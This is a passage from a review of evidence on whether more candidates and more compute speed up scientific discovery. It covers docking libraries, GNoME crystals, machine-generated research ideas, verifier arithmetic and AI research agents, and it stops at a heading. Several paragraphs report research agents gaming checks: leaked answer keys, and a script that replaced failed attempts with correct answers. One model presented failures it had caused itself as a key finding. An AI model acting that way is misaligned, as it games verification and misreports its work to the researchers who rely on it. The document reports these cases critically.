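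*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares the two larger libraries more fairly. The 44% in the table includes any molecule that blocks the enzyme at a concentration below 400 micromolar, which is thousands of times weaker than a typical drug. The researchers therefore took 187 high-scoring molecules from each screen and also applied stricter standards. At 13 micromolar, 27 molecules from the library of 13.2 billion passed, compared with 11 from the library of 1.7 billion. The best molecule from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the best from the smaller one. A library eight times as large thus gave about two and a half times as many strong hits for the same amount of laboratory work.

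The pattern may hold for other proteins. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a screen of 2.6 billion molecules found much more potent compounds than a screen of 7 million, though the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller library.

Having more candidates helped here mainly because docking scores predict binding reasonably well, at least for some proteins. Chemists tested 549 molecules, chosen from across the range of scores, against the D4 dopamine receptor. About a quarter of the best-scoring molecules bound to it, and none of the worst-scoring ones did. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the docking program is a fairly valid test of whether a molecule will bind to the protein.

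The returns from screening more molecules still diminish. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors and then drew random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold, which is the pattern an exponential tail produces.

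Bigger libraries also contain more molecules that score well by mistake. In one screen of 1.3 billion molecules, the program scored the wrong form of more than 98 of the top 100, with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 gets a top score by mistake. A library of a million then contains ten of these mis-scored molecules, and a chemist who tests the top 100 wastes a tenth of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, and they fill the whole top 100. The best remedy they tried was to also pick molecules from further down the list, where the scores are still good and mis-scored molecules are rarer. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of mis-scored molecules among those picked from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

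Brute force may also be unnecessary. ChemSTEP, the method that Mailhot and colleagues introduced, docks a random sample of the library, picks out high scorers that differ from one another, docks molecules that resemble those, and repeats. On the 13.2 billion library it began with a random 1%. After docking another 0.2% it had found 84% of the molecules that a full search would have ranked highest. This works because similar molecules tend to score similarly, so the landscape is far from random in Cunningham's sense. (They could check the result because AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, and they had docked all 360 million of those.)

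None of these hits is a drug. The best AmpC inhibitor blocks an enzyme in a test tube, and turning it into a medicine would still require animal studies and years of clinical trials. Docking improves the early chemistry, as combinatorial chemistry and robots also did. How well a docking score predicts benefit to patients is unknown, and Scannell and Bosley's argument depends on that correlation. Most of the evidence for bigger libraries comes from one group of researchers, some of whom have founded companies that use docking.

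### Ten times the compute, again and again

Drug companies mostly increased the number of physical tests they ran. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five fields that increased their calculations instead, comparing how much computing power each field used with how well it did.

| Field | Measure of compute | Measure of success | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
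|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Operations per second | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Capacity of the US forecasters' computers | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Total computation used | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
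| Oil | Capacity of BP's computers | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019, and the Go records begin in 1990. Thompson and colleagues took their weather forecasts and computer records from the US government's weather agency. Its three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017.

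In every field, each equal step of progress required multiplying compute by the same factor. Improving forecast accuracy by about one degree takes a thousand times the compute, and the next degree takes another thousandfold increase. In chess, this happens because each extra move ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. In weather forecasting, halving the width of the blocks into which a model divides the atmosphere takes eight times the calculation, because the blocks shrink in all three dimensions.

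The improvement looks less disappointing in odds than in Elo points. Elo ratings are logarithmic, like earthquake magnitudes but unlike degrees of temperature, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. An extra 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by about four, and a thousand times the compute multiplies them by about 65.

In these figures, "explains" means only that compute and success moved together. Algorithms also improved over the same years, and Thompson and colleagues count the ones needed to use bigger machines as part of the effect of compute. They argue that compute does cause the improvement because engineers test this directly, for example by letting a forecasting model run for two hours instead of one. That is good evidence that compute helps, but weaker evidence that it accounts for half or more of the success. They also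 cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do it.

The protein and oil estimates are less reliable. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to work out the compute. Two of the five describe versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and the company completely redesigned the system between them, so compute can't explain all of the improvement. For oil, Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four companies they meant to study, because the data were too few or looked wrong. They also estimate that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year with unchanged compute. Over two decades, more compute would have to offset a fall of nearly 300 points. A success rate can't fall by more than 100 points, so the 43-point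 figure isn't useful as a forecast.

Even with these doubts, all five fields have an important advantage over drug discovery, because engineers can check their programs against the result they actually want. The result of a chess game is known soon, and the next day's temperature is free to check. Drilling a well is expensive, but it settles the question. Engineers could therefore keep correcting their programs, and extra volume kept improving the results, at a logarithmic rate. Docking has the same advantage as long as the goal is to block an enzyme in a test tube. Drug companies get their answer from patients, late and for very few candidates, so they can multiply laboratory tests for decades without learning that the tests favor the wrong drugs.

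The five fields could afford this logarithmic rate of progress because chips kept getting cheaper. Even so, each had long periods when its spending on computing rose by orders of magnitude. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow wherever compute stops getting cheaper.

### 380,000 crystals

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced a much larger increase in candidates. Its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) learned from about 48,000 known stable materials to approximate the quantum calculations that show whether a crystal will hold together, then scanned millions of possible structures. Kohli (2026) reports in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that it found 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. They include 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors for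 batteries, 25 times as many as researchers had reported before.

Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, equates this with 800 years of scientific progress. His comparison implies a rate of 475 stable crystals a year and counts each prediction as a finished discovery. He also says the promising candidates still need to be synthesised and tested.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were trivial variations on known materials. Stability is a fairly low bar, since known materials such as table salt are stable too. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the predicted compositions were mostly credible, so they objected mainly to the lack of novelty and usefulness.

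When Google DeepMind published the list, other researchers had already made 736 of the crystals independently. This confirms that some of the predictions were right, but it doesn't show that the list led anyone to a material they would otherwise have missed.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted compounds, and in 2023 it reported about 40 new ones in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that none was new. They thought that in about two-thirds of the cases the robot had probably made a known material whose atoms are partly shuffled, while the prediction had assumed a perfectly ordered crystal. The weak point was verification, which relied on the laboratory's software to identify what the robot had made from X-ray patterns.

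GNoME increased the number of known or predicted stable materials about ninefold. If the new crystals were random draws from the same distribution as the old ones, we would expect them to set about two new records for any given property, such as how well a material conducts lithium ions. Two better battery materials could be worth a great deal. But finding them by brute force would mean making and measuring all 380,000 new crystals, which would take one laboratory more than 400 years at the pace the A-Lab reported.

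## Are machine-made ideas varied, and can the good ones be picked out?

Every molecule in a docking library is different, because the supplier lists each compound once. A language model, however, may generate the same idea repeatedly in different words. If it does so a hundred times, researchers have to read a hundred proposals to get one idea.

The best-known test of machine-made research ideas is from 2024 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now long out of date. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 language-processing researchers $300 each to write up a new idea for prompting language models better. An AI agent wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, so that the prose wouldn't reveal the author, and 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing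 which were which. (Some people did both jobs, so 104 took part in all.)

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three kinds of test. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas may have been fairly ordinary ones from good researchers, though, because 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

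The agent relied on volume, generating 4,000 ideas on each topic. Its prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. The running total of distinct ideas levelled off, so another 4,000 would have added very few. If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, the best of 4,000 independent ideas scores about 8.3, while the best of 200 scores about 5.3.

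Two hundred ideas on one narrow topic is still far more than most researchers would think of. The study also collected only 49 human ideas across seven topics, too few to show how quickly people's ideas start to repeat. If 4,000 researchers each proposed a way to make language models better at mathematics, many of their proposals would probably be near-copies too.

### After a hundred hours of work

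The reviewers in that study judged proposals, and a proposal can look good and still fail. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose topics and was randomly assigned a human or AI idea from them. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, which expert reviewers scored blind.

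| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and their lead disappeared. It is less certain that they fell behind. The human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty if each review counts as a separate piece of evidence, but none of the differences is significant if each idea counts once, because 43 projects are too few.

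An idea's score as a proposal was mostly a poor predictor of its score after someone had carried it out, which makes it harder to pick out good ideas early. The AI ideas rated most exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting than the rest once carried out, though this may be luck, since there were only 24 AI ideas.

The agent's own selection may have contributed to the fall. It put forward only the ideas that its ranking model placed highest, and a ranking based on proposals favours ideas that read well, an advantage that a hundred hours of experiments would remove.

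### Newer models build bridges

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap each was meant to fill, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or two bodies of work that nobody had connected.

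Of the human ideas, 12% aimed to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Merging existing methods was the main approach in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas.

Chen and colleagues summarise variety with *normalized entropy*:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₇ log p₇) / log 7

where p₁ to p₇ are the shares of ideas in each of seven categories. A source that uses all seven equally scores 1, and one that uses a single category scores 0. On the kind of gap, human ideas scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. Bigger models were no better. The study included a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), and the larger one had the lower score each time.

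The test probably exaggerates the difference, because its prompt told the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that build a bridge between them, while the human authors had no such instruction. Each model also gave only one idea per set of papers, so the study shows that models tend towards one kind of idea, but not how soon they would repeat a particular idea.

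This finding only partly supports the association argument. Models propose links far more readily than people, as the argument requires. But if only one published idea in eight starts from a missing link, association may be a smaller part of research than the argument assumes. Paul Thagard could break down all the historic discoveries he studied into combinations afterwards, but most of the papers here set out to do something other than combine ideas, such as explain a result, measure something or fix a failure.

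*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents choose and run whole studies for twelve weeks, sharing a preprint server and chat rooms. The subject the agents chose most often was continual learning, which asks how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of their 125 main studies on it, 20% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 conference papers on the same subject. 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the conference papers.

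Those conferences reject most papers that offer nothing new, so the comparison favors the human papers. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, which had not necessarily passed peer review. The human preprints scored only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty. But two Gemini models gave the scores from the text alone, and such judges did badly elsewhere in the same trial.

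Epoch AI tested six models on its own research work and graded the results by hand, as it would an employee's. In Epoch's November report, Hong (2026) found that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

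A machine that relies on its first attempts wastes its main advantage, which is that it can very easily make another. This is fairly easy to correct from outside, since a program like AlphaEvolve can keep requesting more attempts. Reusing existing ideas is harder to correct, because more requests may only produce more of the same.

The evidence on remedies is thin. Listing earlier titles in the prompt wasn't enough in 2024. When Chen and colleagues let a small model, Qwen3-8B, reason at length before answering, the share of its ideas that merely combined papers fell from 21% to 11%. The ideas became less shallow, but this doesn't show that they became more varied. In the 936-agent trial, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, so hiding the scores may help. Some critics also blame companies for training models to give answers that people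 prefer, which would narrow the range of answers before anyone writes a prompt.

### Ten thousand false finds for each true one

Varied ideas are useful only if somebody can find the good ones. Gwern's loop leaves this to a critic model. Suppose one idea in a million is good, and the critic passes every good idea and wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. Even a critic this accurate would pass about 10,000 bad ideas for each good one, and a laboratory that tests 20 candidates a year would need about 500 years to test them all.

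In general, if p is the share of ideas that are good, s the share of good ideas that the critic passes, and f the share of bad ideas that it passes, then the share of accepted ideas that are good is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

For half the accepted ideas in this example to be good, the critic could pass only one bad idea in a million, so it would have to pass 10,000 times fewer bad ideas. If it also rejected half the good ideas, it could pass only one bad idea in two million.

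If three critics each pass 1% of bad ideas and make their mistakes independently, together they would pass one bad idea in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if the second critic rejects only half of the bad ideas that got past the first, and the third rejects only half of the remainder, 2,500 in a million get through. Models from the same family are likely to share blind spots, and Maier reports that the agents in the large trial did.

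Raising the share of good ideas generated can be easier than improving the critic that screens them. If a narrower question or a better generator made one idea in a thousand good, the original critic would pass about ten bad ideas for each good one, and the laboratory could test all eleven in about half a year.

### When more attempts stop helping

Similar arithmetic applies to *repeated sampling*, in which a machine makes many attempts at one problem. Brown and others reported in 2024 that it improves language models' results in programming and reasoning, and Si and colleagues cited that work as a reason for generating so many ideas. How well repeated sampling works depends on the verifier, the check used to pick out correct answers.

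Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the machine submits the first answer that the verifier passes. A perfect verifier passes only right answers, while an imperfect one might pass all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier: right answer | Imperfect verifier: right answer | Imperfect verifier: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
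| 100 | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 50% |

With the perfect verifier, patience eventually pays off. With the imperfect one, extra attempts achieve almost nothing after the first few hundred. Right and wrong answers get through about equally often, so the first to get through is as likely to be wrong as right, no matter how many attempts the machine may make. Stroebl and others made this argument in 2024. If p is now the chance that an attempt is right, the ceiling is

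p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

On a harder problem, where one attempt in 10,000 is right, the same verifier gives a ceiling of about 1%. The ceiling is therefore lowest on the hardest problems, where generating many attempts would otherwise help most.

An imperfect verifier can still save a lot of work if a better one then checks the answers it accepts. On the easier problem, an expert checking those answers by hand would need to look at two, on average, to find a right one. At a ceiling of 1%, she would need to look at about 100, which might still be worth it for an important result.

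### Proofs, tests, experiments and opinions

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the verifiers available in different fields. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by program tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and models' opinions near the bottom.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it accepts almost no wrong proofs. A machine can therefore make a billion attempts, and mathematicians can read only the ones that pass. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and the checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important.

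Program tests can be nearly as good. A machine's proposed method for multiplying matrices is easy to check, because the algebra either works or doesn't. But many tests cover only some of the cases that matter, and a search that tries thousands of programs is good at finding the cases the test leaves out. In the 936-agent trial, the editor of an agent-run journal, itself an agent, read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. One verifier looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then audited its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, the submission's accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

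When the tests are good, a lack of variety may matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users, in a smaller model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and used its scores on public benchmarks to decide what to try next. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

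The researchers had at most eight hours, so this doesn't show that the agents had better ideas than people with months to work would have. But it suggests that a machine can get good results from fairly ordinary ideas if each one is quickly and accurately scored.

The result of an experiment doesn't depend on how persuasive the proposal was. Adam, a robot that worked on yeast genetics, generated hypotheses, tested them and recorded every step, and in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. But what an experiment can verify depends on who interprets it, as the A-Lab's misidentified crystals showed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a newer example, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a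 key finding about what the models could do.

Bad interpretation can turn a sound experiment into a false finding, which raises f even when the equipment works perfectly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. The agents in the large trial also misinterpreted results, once plotting thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

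The agents' journal handled 1,408 model-written reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those drafts disclosed the problem. They therefore passed 31% of the bad drafts and 38% of the good ones, which is hardly better than chance.

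The referees' criticisms became far more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the original data. Tests of criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A model's criticisms can therefore be a good guide to which tests to run, even if its verdicts are worth little.

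Most published AI research agents don't yet make such checks easy. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing, and call the problem the *verification gap*. Although 83% had released their code, only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% described any check that their results were new. Nine systems were meant to run experiments and learn from the results without help, but only one had outside confirmation built into that process, and it was older than today's language models. These figures measure what developers disclosed, so some developers may have been more careful than they appear. The people who classified the systems for the study also agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

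### Can a model learn to judge ideas?

Most early ideas have no proof or experiment behind them, so they can only be judged by opinion. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 existing judges on pairs of AI research ideas taken from real papers. In some pairs, a conference had accepted one paper and rejected the other. In others, one paper had gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The best existing judge on the acceptance pairs got 62.8% right, and the best on the citation pairs got 60.6%.

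Xin and colleagues then trained their own judge, a small model called IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs. It got 67.8% and 72.4% right, which is a real improvement. Human reviewers don't set a very high standard. In the 2024 study, they agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, and the best model judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time.

Judges at this level are much worse than the critic in the base-rate example. Suppose a judge's scores for good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, and it ranks the good idea above the bad one in 72.4% of pairs. If it is strict enough to pass only 1% of bad ideas, it will also reject about 93% of good ones. With one good idea in a million, it would pass about 145,000 bad ideas for each good one, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a one-in-a-million idea should be easier to tell from a bad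 one than an accepted paper is from a rejected one.

Some of the judges' errors were also systematic. Xin and colleagues had experts choose one idea from each of 50 pairs, which each contained a human idea and a model's. General-purpose judges, trained to recognise good answers of any kind, agreed with the experts on only 8% to 41% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. IdeaReward agreed on 98% to 100%. But its training data included pairs that set human ideas against machine ones, so it may partly have learned to recognise machine writing, which would be little help in choosing among ideas that all came from machines.

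Judges that could search for existing papers still rated published ideas as new. Epoch AI's test in November found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A critic built from the same model as the generator is therefore likely to rate the generator's ideas too highly.

### Learning from people or from the world

IdeaReward learned largely from referees' scores and citations, so at best it can predict what researchers will like. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) distinguishes models trained on human judgement, which mainly spread existing knowledge, from models trained on real-world results, which can add to it. A model of the second kind might write a program, run it and learn from whether it worked.

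How much extra computing helps depends on how the model was trained. A model trained on human judgement can say roughly what an expert would think when asked once, and asking many more times adds little. A model that can check its answers against the world may keep improving them, so Cunningham thinks it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem if the solution is widely useful. The two verifiers in the table differ in the same way, but here the verifier also shapes the model during training.

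Cunningham calls the distinction a continuum and accepts that models trained on human judgement sometimes outperform people. This can happen because combining many people's judgements cancels out some of their mistakes. But combining judgements can't cancel a mistake that nearly everybody makes, and a discovery machine would most need to recognise the ideas that nearly everybody underrates.

An obvious next step would be to train a judge of ideas on how the ideas turned out, but finding that out could take a lot of time. If each of the 19,670 training pairs needed two new ideas, and each idea took the 103 hours that researchers spent on average in the 2025 study, testing them all would take about four million hours, or 2,000 working years. Using each idea in several pairs would reduce that considerably, but the judge would then learn from a narrower range of ideas. Agents can run some machine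 learning experiments in half an hour, whereas training data on ideas for new drugs would have to come from clinical trials.

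## Do AI research agents discover more when given more compute?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research over many turns, using tools such as a code editor and a literature search. If agents can propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, more compute should lead to more discoveries. In most tests so far it did at first, but the size of the gains and how soon they ran out varied between tests.

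An agent can use more compute by thinking for longer, running more experiments, or running as more copies at once. Switching to a better model is a separate change, although it often happens at the same time, and any improvement that comes from it isn't evidence that more compute helps.

### Paying for more thought

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the cleanest test of thinking time. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. The model has 120 hours and no token limit, so compute is scarce for experiments but not for inference.

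Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model's *compute multiplier* is the experimental compute used by the best expert to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model used to reach it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours on the chip to match what the best expert achieved in 40.

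To test the effect of extra thinking, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, was run on six of the problems at three levels of reasoning effort. A fourth version had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with each setting, but the last step, from the highest ordinary setting to forced thinking, raised it by a factor of only 1.38 and increased the total cost by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the step may have had no effect. A gain is still plausible, because the model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, list conditions for abandoning an experiment, and read more widely.

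A newer model, Opus 5.5, did at least as well as the forced-thinking version, which cost 42% more to run. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a 1.38-fold gain equals about six weeks of progress at that rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn then had another model sort 540 of the final submissions by how far they departed from published work. Among runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5, the most common type was a combination of published components, which is the simplest form of association. None of the submissions, and none of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, contained a component that was missing from the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too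 little for anyone to invent something.

These problems also come with a fast, reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance.

### Longer runs and longer lists

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question and works on them for up to 12 hours. In each cycle of work, it launches up to ten tasks, some to analyse the data and others to read papers, and stores the results in a shared record that it uses to plan the next cycle (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

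Academic groups who worked with Mitchener and colleagues on the project judged its results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. They reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, up to the maximum of 20 tested. This is about as direct a claim as anyone has made that discovery grows in proportion to compute.

The same groups also estimated how long the work would have taken them, and their estimates only about doubled when the number of cycles rose from 5 to 20. If output doubles whenever cycles quadruple, it grows with the square root of the number of cycles, so ten times as many cycles would produce roughly three times as much. The estimates were also imprecise. The seven estimates for a full run averaged 6.1 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months, and they came from the developers' own collaborators.

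A longer list of findings also needs more checking. Other scientists examined 102 statements from three of the reports and judged 79% to be accurate. The share was highest, at 86%, for statements based on data analysis. It was only 58% for statements that interpreted the data and the literature together, which come closest to being associations.

The boldest claim of this kind came from a team in Shanghai, who claimed in July 2025 to have found the first scaling law for scientific discovery. Their paper, on the design of neural networks, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They have since revised it and retitled it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The new abstract no longer mentions a scaling law, but the paper still concludes that more compute reliably brings more discoveries.

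Xu and colleagues' system, ASI-ARCH, searches for better versions of linear attention, a way for a language model to use earlier text with less computation. It proposes a design, writes the code, trains a small model, analyses the result and tries again. Over 1,773 experiments and about 10,000 hours of chip time, it found 105 designs that the researchers call state of the art. The number of these designs rose almost linearly with chip time.

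A constant hit rate produces such a line, and the threshold was low. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the existing design used as the baseline. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of those in larger models, and 105 passed. A design could count without beating the other 104, because the threshold was fixed. The best design improved only modestly on earlier ones. When the researchers scaled up the five most promising designs, the best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, an earlier human design.

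Critics asked whether the system had fitted itself to the tests that guided its search, and whether designs that win in tiny models also win in large ones. When Xu and colleagues trained the five finalists at 65 times the size used in the search, the designs still beat DeltaNet on average. But their lead was 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.29 points on six new ones, which is consistent with some overfitting.

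### Why agents stall

Other researchers have given agents more compute and found that progress stopped. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four tasks that a computer can score, including a programming contest problem and the training of a small language model. They compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each setup had the same total budget.

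On the contest problem, the four separate agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. Tan and colleagues found that agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their history grew. The team of agents typically changed about 150 lines of code at a time at first and about 30 later, and the amount it reasoned before each change fell by about three-quarters. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated chip, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new candidate, and those turns used two-thirds of the money.

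The remedy was to clear the agents' history. Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled on the contest problem and let each attempt 30 more proposals. In some runs the agents kept their full history, and in others they kept only the best solution so far.

| Agents | Gain from carrying on | Gain from starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
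| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Starting afresh also cost little more than half as much, because a model has to reprocess its history at every turn. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the team's 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The difference between the columns is therefore more convincing than the order of the three rows, which could easily change.

Part of the plateau therefore came from how people run agents, and better software could remove that part. But fresh starts had diminishing returns too. In the main experiment, the team's score on the contest problem rose by 11.2% after the first fresh start, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third.

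Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MLS-Bench* that more compute improved an agent's scores only up to a point. Their benchmark has 140 tasks, each of which asks an agent to improve one component of a machine learning system in a way that also works in other settings. On some of the quicker tasks, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more compute in three ways: many independent first proposals, more rounds of experiments, and an evolutionary search in the style of AlphaEvolve. On simpler tasks, the best score rose and soon levelled off. On a harder one, it levelled off below the best human method, even though the agent could see that method's code. The evolutionary search also overfitted, doing worse in a hidden setting while its visible scores held up or improved. Making many attempts against an imperfect verifier causes the same kind of problem.

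Agents may also use experimental compute badly. In five tasks on training language models, the usual rules allowed three full training runs. Lyu and colleagues replaced the first two with an equal compute budget that agents could divide among up to 20 smaller tests. Only one of the five models, GPT-5.4, benefited from that freedom, though a good researcher ought to. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse than under the usual rules.

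Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones seem to make better use of long runs. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts and 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's improved further after the first 30 of their 40 hours on the chip.

Faster chips don't help an AI research agent unless it plans experiments that use them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, from first idea to final draft. The researchers then had one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, repeat eight of the topics on faster chips. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10, and they concluded that the bottleneck was experiment design rather than compute.

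That may be right, but the test is weak. Three attempts at each of eight topics make only 24 papers per condition, so a difference of a quarter of a point could easily be luck. Other AI agents scored the papers, although they could inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues also describe the upgraded hardware as one H100 in one passage and eight in another, so the size of the increase is unclear. Their observations of Codex's habits are more informative. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper and often presented its work as a pilot study, and it would probably do the same on a more powerful machine.

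### Karpathy's 700 experiments

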